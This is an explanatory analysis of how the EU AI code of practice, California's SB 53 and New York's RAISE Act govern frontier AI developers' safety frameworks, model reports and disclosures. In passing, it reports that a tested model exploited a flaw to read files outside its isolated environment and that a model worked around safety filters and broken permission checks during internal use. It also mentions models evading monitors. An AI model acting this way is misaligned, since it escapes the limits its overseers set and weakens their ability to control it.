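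The third tier closely follows the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. The code requires a company to define a tier that its model has not yet reached, so if a model reached Tier 3, OpenAI would have to define a fourth. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models become more dangerous.

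According to the European Commission's text, developers must apply their tiers with a safety margin that allows for capability gains after testing, tests that failed to draw out everything a model could do, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

For each risk with tiers, a signatory's framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model is at Tier 2 for biological weapons might give a 30% chance of reaching Tier 3 within a year. The AI Office could use these forecasts to prepare, and later compare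 them with what happened to see whether a company habitually underestimates its models.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its framework every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it. The assessment must consider the models the company expects to have over the next year. It must also list and explain every departure from the framework and, if more seem likely, include a plan to prevent them.

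The assessment is close to a compliance audit that the company carries out on itself. Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment, so a record of broken commitments might stay inside the company unless the AI Office asked for it. The code does require signatories to be able to document their key decisions on risk if the AI Office asks.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they must write down the criteria beforehand. CSET considers this an important safeguard because it prevents companies from adjusting the criteria to suit a particular release.

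Measure 1.3 allows a company to update its framework if the framework remains at least "state-of-the-art" and the company records how and why it made each change. A company that wanted to release a model above its limit could therefore try to raise the limit first. It would have to explain the change in a document that the AI Office receives within five business days, which would let the regulator see a convenient revision but would not prevent it.

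### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report applies the framework to one model, or to several if readers could not understand them separately. Its main argument, required by Measure 7.2, is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must also describe the conditions under which the justification would fail and how it decided to proceed, including any influence from governments or external evaluators. For instance, a developer might argue that a model's biological knowledge is acceptable because filters block dangerous requests. It would then need to say that this argument fails if there is a reliable way around the filters.

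Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with human performance where such a comparison applies. The developer must also compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model, and describe the limitations of its safeguards. A developer can present a favourable selection of tests in a system card, but a signatory that left a relevant result out of its Model Report would breach the code.

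For every relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which the AI Office can use to check how a score came about. For example, a model might fail a hacking test because the software crashed or because the model refused to take part. The low score would then be poor evidence of the model's abilities, and someone reading the samples could notice the problem.

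Five samples will probably reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a fault affects a share *p* of all runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. A fault in 30% of runs would appear about 83% of the time, but one in 5% of runs only about 23% of the time. Finding the rarer fault with 95% probability would take 59 samples. The code addresses this by letting the AI Office request "a sufficiently large number" of samples later. It also requires the developer to include any runs that materially affect the developer's understanding of a risk.

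The report must also outline the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and behaviour. Measure 7.5 requires it to include any information the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient model architecture or a chain of thought that people can no longer read easily. Few companies would publish such details voluntarily, since competitors could use them.

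The report also includes the model's intended behaviour, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) and the security measures that protect its parameters. Under Measure 7.4, developers also attach available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers. The European Commission's text specifies that attaching these reports does not mean endorsing them, so developers can pass evaluators' criticism to the AI Office without agreeing with it.

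### Release-day filing, delays and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report "by the time" it places the model on the market, so it can file the report on the day of release. It may remove passages only if national security laws require it to.

Measure 7.7 also allows a company to delay its report by up to 15 business days, or about three weeks, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the justification under Measure 7.2 and the changes to the risk landscape under Measure 7.5. The full evaluation results, the samples and the external evaluators' reports can follow with the final version. During those weeks, the public could already be using the model while the AI Office has the developer's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

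After release, a signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The grounds include new capabilities from further training or tools, a serious incident, or better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the signatory must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before making the changed version available. It has five business days after internal approval to share the update with the AI Office, so the office may receive it after people have started using the new version.

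Companies must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each update draws on a full risk assessment, so METR reads the code as also requiring external evaluation every six months, subject to the usual exceptions.

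This reporting largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. The code extends risk management to the development and use of models, but ties the first Model Report to release on the market. A developer could use a powerful model in its own research for months before the AI Office received a report devoted to it. The six-month plans in reports on earlier models and the forecasts in the framework might offer some warning.

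### A report without an approval

The AI Office receives the Model Report but does not approve the release. The code does not require the developer to wait after filing or the Office to reply, and under Measure 4.2 the developer decides whether to proceed. The lack of a reply by release day therefore does not mean that the Office has judged the model safe or even read the report. The Commission can intervene later with the enforcement powers it gained in August 2026.

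A system of prior approval would give the AI Office more control, but it would make every release depend on how quickly officials could review hundreds of technical results. The code's chairs doubted that the office had enough people even for supervision. In July 2025 they backed a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but described a small group constantly facing urgent deadlines, with nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and direct approaches to leading experts.

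The quality of this review matters because the report is mainly the developer's own account. Under the code, the AI Office can check that account by requesting more samples, comparing the company's claims with the external evaluators' findings, and asking for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. Signatories must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release. According to METR, the AI Office also runs an online tool for whistleblowers. All these methods depend on officials having enough time and expertise to know what to ask.

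### When a signatory must publish a summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer", or a framework summary if all their models are.

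Read narrowly, the measure requires publication only when it would serve a purpose that confidential reporting cannot. A developer could argue that the people who need the information (its own staff, the external evaluators and the AI Office) already have it. CSET read the measure as allowing publication only "under limited conditions" and criticised it for reducing public scrutiny. The opening words support the narrow reading. "Insofar as necessary" would have been enough to limit the amount of detail, but the drafters added "if", which implies that sometimes a company need not publish anything.

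A broader reading rests on the two exceptions, which would have little purpose if companies could already withhold a summary whenever they considered it unnecessary. Excusing models that are no more dangerous than their predecessors implies that developers should normally publish summaries for models that advance the frontier. On this reading, "insofar as" determines how much they include.

The code's recitals offer some support for the broader reading. They direct readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and they recognise the importance of involving civil society and academia in understanding models' effects. Independent researchers can contribute more if they know what a developer has already tested and what it found.

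Neither reading is conclusive. The exceptions could be there only to assure developers of minor models that they need not consider the question. The measure's drafting history may also favour the narrow view. *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency elements. Still, the broader reading explains more of the text, and a company releasing the most capable model on the market would struggle to argue that no outsider needed to know how it had assessed the risks.

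In practice the developer first decides whether to publish a summary, and the code does little to test that decision. Measure 10.2 does not require a signatory that publishes no summary to explain why, although a signatory that uses no external evaluator must justify this in its Model Report. The measure also sets no deadline for publication, so a developer that waited until months after release could claim to have complied, unless the AI Office took a stricter view.

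### What signatories have published

Several signatories have published frameworks since the code appeared, but the documents do not always show whether the code was the reason. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared company frameworks with the code's measures. It included xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Both companies had signed the safety chapter. The comparison also included a framework updated in July 2025 by Meta, which had refused to sign. These documents continue the voluntary practice that began in 2023, so their publication is weak evidence that Measure 10.2 had any effect.

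Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is more closely connected to the EU code. Anthropic published it in December 2025 as a response to SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and said it covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework. That risk is on the EU code's list but not on California's, which suggests that the framework is now meant to meet the EU code's requirements too.

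Anthropic also publishes system cards and, every three to six months, Risk Reports that explain whether it will continue developing and deploying its models given their risks. The Risk Reports, which independent external parties can review, cover some of the same subjects as the justification in a Model Report, so the public may learn much of what the AI Office learns about Anthropic's reasoning. But only the AI Office is entitled to the full results and random samples.

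OpenAI explicitly links its Frontier Governance Framework to the code. The document, published on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU duties began to apply, serves as the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework. For individual models, OpenAI prepares Model Reports and publishes "details of these assessments in system cards" or other documents at launch. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also cites system cards as part of the company's approach to safety under the code. OpenAI seems to treat them as the public counterpart of its Model Reports.

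On several points, OpenAI's public framework promises less than the code requires:

| Subject | The code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | No tiers; the approach "remains exploratory" |
| When models will reach the next tier | Estimates with reasons | No estimates |
| Reports on the most capable models | An update at least every six months, with exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to update |
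| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

The forecasts may have been left out legitimately. The code requires them in the full framework, but a public summary can omit commercially sensitive material, which could include a company's estimate of its own progress. The absence of tiers for manipulation is harder to explain by confidentiality, because OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model at scale. But the code requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation.

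A company can shorten a rule without loosening it, so brevity alone does not explain the differences over updates. These differences do not release OpenAI from the code, which it has signed in full. The AI Office can check whether the unredacted framework contains the stricter rules, but the public can see only the summary.

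## California's SB 53: published frameworks, release reports and confidential summaries

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Unlike the EU's AI Office, state officials do not receive a fuller, unredacted copy. The law lists the topics a framework must cover and sets deadlines for publishing it, but the developer chooses its own safety rules.

### Models and companies covered

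As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

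A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. The law therefore covers a company before its model is finished. A startup that downloaded another company's frontier model and fine-tuned it with 10^24 operations would probably not qualify, because it would have done only about a hundredth of the required computing itself.

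A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large group therefore counts as large. Revenue from any business counts, but investment does not. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed the threshold.

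### Which harms count as catastrophic

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Thousands of unrelated frauds carried out by a model would fall outside the definition, even if the losses totaled several billion dollars.

SB 53 also excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion fits the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave pathogens as an example. A search engine can lead someone to information about the deadliest known pathogens, but a frontier model could combine such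 information into guidance for making a new one. That guidance would probably not be "substantially similar" to any public source, so the risk would still count.

The act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lost share value does not count as property damage. If a model's cyberattack caused $200 million in physical damage and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count towards the threshold. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

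### The ten topics of a framework

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under the California law. The table compares that document with the ten topics in the law.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Draws on ISO 42001, the US government's NIST risk framework and METR's proposal for scaling policies |
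| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Safeguards based on the assessments | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Tests before release; possible approval for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable |
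| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Updates to the framework, and how to tell when a modified model needs a new transparency report | An assessment of the framework at least every 12 months; no specific test for modified models under California law |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff screening |
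| Critical safety incidents | An internal plan for detecting, investigating and reporting them |
| Internal governance | An internal Safety Advisory Group, legal reviews and board oversight of material updates |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |

OpenAI's framework is narrower than the statute on two topics. One is internal use. The law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, such as the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For internal models, the framework covers only that example, and only in some cases. An employee who used an internal model to plan a cyberattack would also create an internal-use risk, even if the model obeyed every instruction.

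The other topic is modified models. OpenAI does not clearly explain how it decides that a modified version needs a new report in California. It does list circumstances in which it would update its reports under the EU code, and it says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. OpenAI could argue that these passages are enough, since the law does not specify how detailed a description must be.

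### A standard that the developer writes

Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a framework's wording determines what would count as a breach. For example, OpenAI's second tier for weapons of mass destruction covers a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI tests for this with evaluations that approximate the danger. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model had reached a new tier, but the public framework does not give them. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

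This wording makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI could decide that a model had not reached the tier, even though it scored above the chosen level, and still have followed its framework. An outsider would need the scores, the other evidence and a record of the discussion to show otherwise. Some room for judgment is useful, though, because experts have to weigh conflicting results and a rigid rule could force a company to ignore good evidence.

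Promises about publication are much easier to check, because anyone can look for a missing document without access to the company's records. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

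The case for letting companies write their own rules is that they hold much of the technical expertise and the field changes quickly. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The enacted text provides for much less verification than this suggests. It gives no agency a specific power to inspect a developer's tests and does not require anyone to approve a framework. The Attorney General can sue over a breach, but would first need some reason to suspect one. The Carnegie report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California faces in carrying out the law.

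Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary policies alongside the frameworks they wrote for regulators. If the duty to comply covers only the document a company designates, the company can make more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without being legally bound by them.

The statute does not settle whether this works. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could also describe the voluntary policies. But it requires each developer to publish "a" framework and comply with "its own", which suggests a single document. The companies' reading seems more natural. Even so, a company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could violate the law's separate ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

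### Yearly reviews and the 30-day rule

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the review, so if it decides no change is needed, the public may see no sign that the review took place.

If the developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". Lowering the level of risk at which safeguards apply would surely be material, even if the edit were short. A new list of the tests used to measure that risk is harder to classify, because the tests may determine whether a model reaches that level.

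Developers can publish a change up to 30 days after making it, so the public may not know the current rules during that time. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 10 June and publish the change on 30 June. The transparency report due on 10 June might reveal the new threshold, but the law does not specifically require the report to identify recent changes. The law could have closed this gap by letting changes take effect only once they were published.

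The law also does not require the justification to satisfy anyone, or the new version to be as strict as the old one. When its compliance framework came out, Anthropic argued, accurately, that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". A company can still abandon them openly and face whatever criticism its published justification provokes from customers, journalists or legislators.

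### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

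None of these facts concerns catastrophic risk. A smaller developer could release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons and satisfy this duty without mentioning the danger. The law encourages but does not require developers to disclose more.

Large developers must also include in their release reports summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" their own frameworks, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the frameworks. The law prescribes no test, method or pass mark, so each developer's framework determines what its report has to cover.

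SB 53 gives release reports common headings but does not make their results comparable. Suppose one company's framework calls for a test of 100 virology questions and treats a score above 80 as a warning. Its report must summarise the test and the result. A competitor that relies on interviews with biologists would summarise the interviews. Both reports could comply, but a reader could not tell from them which model was more dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had observed that existing model cards varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others.

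Because the summary requirement is tied to the framework, a report can also omit important evidence. If the first company ran a separate research trial in which its model greatly helped novices, it might argue that the trial was not an assessment under its framework and needed no summary. Omitting the trial would be legally risky, because a report that described only the reassuring results could be misleading.

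SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it does not define the term. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. Because companies often update a model several times after release, a developer that set a high threshold could make a series of small improvements without issuing another report.

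### What one system card disclosed

A developer can put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on topics such as biology.

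The introduction describes the model as multilingual, with text as its only output, and refers readers to a usage policy and a support page. It also identifies Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as the document the company uses to meet its obligations in California and the EU.

The findings on risk are much more informative. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which met the first of the company's two thresholds for such weapons. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the second, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic released the model with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from the model's own misconduct to "low" from "very low", citing recent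 disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and named METR as an external tester of the model's ability to automate AI research. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that this risk was low. During other external testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its isolated test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Readers can learn of an unfavourable result from outside testing, though here they do so through Anthropic's summary.

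One result shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. In a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and was so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic had chosen the test, set the tier and decided what the score meant. SB 53 does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, but it leaves developers the same freedom to interpret tests on weapons or cyberattacks.

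The card is weak evidence of the law's effect, since Anthropic published detailed cards before the law existed. Its chapters on the model's welfare and general abilities also go well beyond what the law requires. A developer could meet California's requirements with a few pages.

### Internal use and the confidential summaries

A developer "deploys" a model by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so a company can use a model internally without publishing a transparency report. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment either. Otherwise, a developer would have to publish a report before external evaluators could help produce the results it includes. A limited commercial release would still count as deployment, because the definition does not require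 the model to be open to the public.

Internal use of a model can be dangerous even without customer access, because a company might let the model write code, run experiments or manage computer systems before its safeguards are complete. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, for instance, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish users' tasks. The public learned of these cases because Anthropic released the model and chose to describe them.

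Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their own internal use of frontier models. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose risk assessments for internal models publicly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the switch to confidential filing among the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. It still considered the filings particularly important because the most serious risks might appear well before release.

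This duty is broader in one respect than the transparency report because it covers "any" assessment, including one not carried out under the developer's framework. An unplanned study that found a model evading its monitors would qualify if it assessed catastrophic risk. But the provision does not itself require an assessment, so a company that had not carried one out would have nothing to summarise. The company could still be breaking its framework if it had promised to assess internal use.

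Developers must file every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they set and report to the office in writing. The schedule does not need the office's approval. A company might reasonably choose to file at each major stage of training, which could give officials more timely information than fixed dates. An annual schedule would be harder to defend, because a company can train and replace a model within a year. The law does not define "reasonable", so a court might have to decide whether a schedule qualifies.

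Even with these weaknesses, California may learn about a model earlier than the EU does, since the EU's first Model Report is due only at release. If a company began using a model internally in January and released it in October, it would have to make several filings under California's default schedule before its first public report, provided it had made assessments.

Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for these summaries and incident reports. It quotes the filing duty but does not explain what a useful summary should contain. The statute does not require developers to attach test results or name the model, so the office could receive a general conclusion with little evidence.

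California exempted the filings from its public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The statute requires the office to review developers' incident reports and publish anonymised information about them each year, but it requires neither for the internal-use summaries. It also authorises officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. Officials may have other powers to share them. Still, the law does not clearly require anyone to read a summary, even a worrying one.

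### Redactions

Developers may redact information from the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. For example, a company might state that it had removed two paragraphs about a filter for biological requests because attackers could use them to evade the filter. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

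This rule lets readers see that something is missing. It is more useful for the framework, which the company must publish in full apart from its redactions, than for the transparency report, where the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. A company can leave a detail out of a summary without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

The law does not require developers to send the removed passages to the state. Officials who doubt a redaction was necessary would have to get the original text another way, such as through a lawsuit.

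### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or a confidential filing. However, the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

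A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, and later research proves this wrong. If the company had run careful tests and fairly reported the results, the exception should protect it. If its own staff had warned that the tests failed because of a software fault, the chief executive might still have believed the announcement, but it would be hard to call that belief reasonable.

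The exception is useful because without it, a company might avoid saying anything specific about risks that nobody can yet measure well. But it also makes the ban harder to enforce, because the Attorney General may need to find out what the company knew when it made the statement. The evidence would be in test logs, internal messages and employees' memories. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 contains no general duty to keep detailed test records. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a company redacts from its published documents.

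## New York's RAISE Act: from the June 2025 bill to the text that applies in January 2027

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned companies from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops that ban. It takes most of its disclosure duties from SB 53, but it also requires large developers to register with the state and lets a state office demand more information from them.

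### A signature with conditions

Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months to act on the bill. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass amendments that she and the legislature had already agreed on. This kind of follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, lets a governor sign a bill she objects to instead of vetoing it.

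Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum in which Hochul listed the changes, including published frameworks with "standardized criteria", incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive the reports. She also wrote that if an unaffiliated company had modified the model involved in an incident, the developer reporting it could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The amendments contain no such statement, although they let developers amend a report when they learn more.

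Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. They replaced the June article and postponed the law. The June text was to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it was signed, so it may technically have been in force for eight days before the new text replaced it.

### What the amendments replaced

The table compares the New York State Senate's print of the bill passed in June 2025 with the replacement text, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026).

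| Subject | June 2025 | Text for January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one for over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent in total on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, affiliates included |
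| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Limit on releases | No release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only the limits in the developer's own framework |
| Officials' access to the safety document | Nearly unredacted, on request | The redacted version that everyone can read |
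| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests | No general duty |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The old cost test depended on market prices, because a developer would have priced the computing for its final training run at average cloud rates when training began. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 71 million chip-hours and cost $143 million at $2 an hour, but only $71 million at $1. As prices fell, the law would have stopped covering models trained with the same amount of computing. Outsiders would also have struggled to check the developer's own estimate. Revenue is easier to establish, at least for companies that publish accounts.

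The new test changed which companies have the full duties. A startup that had spent $300 million on training but sold very little would have had all the duties in the June bill, but now has only the lighter ones. The June bill would not have covered a corporation with huge revenue that trained its first frontier model for $80 million, but the final text covers it fully.

The June text also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final text has no such provision, so a distilled model is probably covered only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

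The biggest change is the loss of the release ban. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release even if its developer had fully followed its own protocol, and could have sought an injunction (a court order) to stop the violation. The final article provides only for penalties. A company with a permissive framework can now release a dangerous model without breaking the act, provided it follows the framework and describes the risk honestly.

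The bill did not define the "unreasonable risk" that would trigger the ban, so a company could not know in advance which test results would make a release illegal. Hochul complained that the bill's obligations in general lacked "adequate specificity", and the complaint fits this provision well. The new act keeps part of the idea behind the ban in its statement of intent, which notes that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no section of the act makes this a duty.

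The final text also weakened the rules on internal use. In the June bill, "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before using an unreleased model to run its computer network. The final definition, like California's, covers only giving third parties access to a model, and New York relies on confidential summaries for internal use.

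The final text is stricter than the June bill on a few points. Its threshold for deaths and injuries is lower, and it covers a model that evades its developer's control, which the June definition of critical harm did not list separately. The June bill prohibited only false statements that a developer knowingly made in or about the required documents. The new ban, like California's, also covers careless false statements, wherever they are made.

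The June 2025 bill required a protocol describing protections that, if the developer carried them out, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." The text that applies in January 2027 instead requires a framework describing what the developer does, whether or not that would reduce the risk enough. The paperwork is otherwise similar. Borgia, a practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw "a lot of similarities" between the two, with more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation in the framework.

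### Whether "in detail" adds anything

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. New York lists the same topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

"Handles" suggests current practice, while a company can have an approach to something it has never done. The difference is slight, because both states also require developers to implement and comply with their frameworks. "In detail" could matter more. For instance, OpenAI says in its framework that it "may" seek outside input and that the framework covers internal models "in some cases". Those phrases arguably describe an approach, but they are hard to defend as detailed descriptions because a reader cannot tell which cases OpenAI means or what would lead it to consult an outsider.

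The phrase "in detail" has much less effect on a company that reports using no third-party evaluators, because giving more detail would not require it to use one. The act also does not define how much detail is enough. The June bill had used "in detail" only for the procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. The final text applies the phrase to all ten topics but no longer specifically requires a description of that procedure.

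So New York's wording gives its Attorney General a somewhat better argument against a vague framework than California's wording would. That argument would be stronger if the state office used its rulemaking power to specify what a detailed description must contain.

### Internal-use summaries need an agreed schedule

New York and California both require internal-use summaries every three months by default. In New York, a developer that wants another schedule, such as annual filing, must request it in writing, and the office has to agree. In California, the developer only has to inform the state.

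The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. If a summary described a model evading its monitors, the Attorney General could learn of it without first suing the company. California's act does not mention sharing the summaries.

As in California, this duty does not itself require an assessment. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, overstates the duty by describing it as filing "quarterly assessments". New York's act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

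The act's confidentiality clause cites the wrong section. It exempts assessments of internal-use risk from the state's freedom of information law, but it cites section 1421, which covers frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to file summaries of these assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the intention is clear enough.

### The disclosure statement

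New York's section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. California has no similar provision.

The statement must give the company's name and any other names it uses, its main address and New York offices, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list all owners who hold a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Few publicly traded companies have such an owner, so many will have nobody to list.

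Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A private company that brings in a large new investor will probably have to file again.

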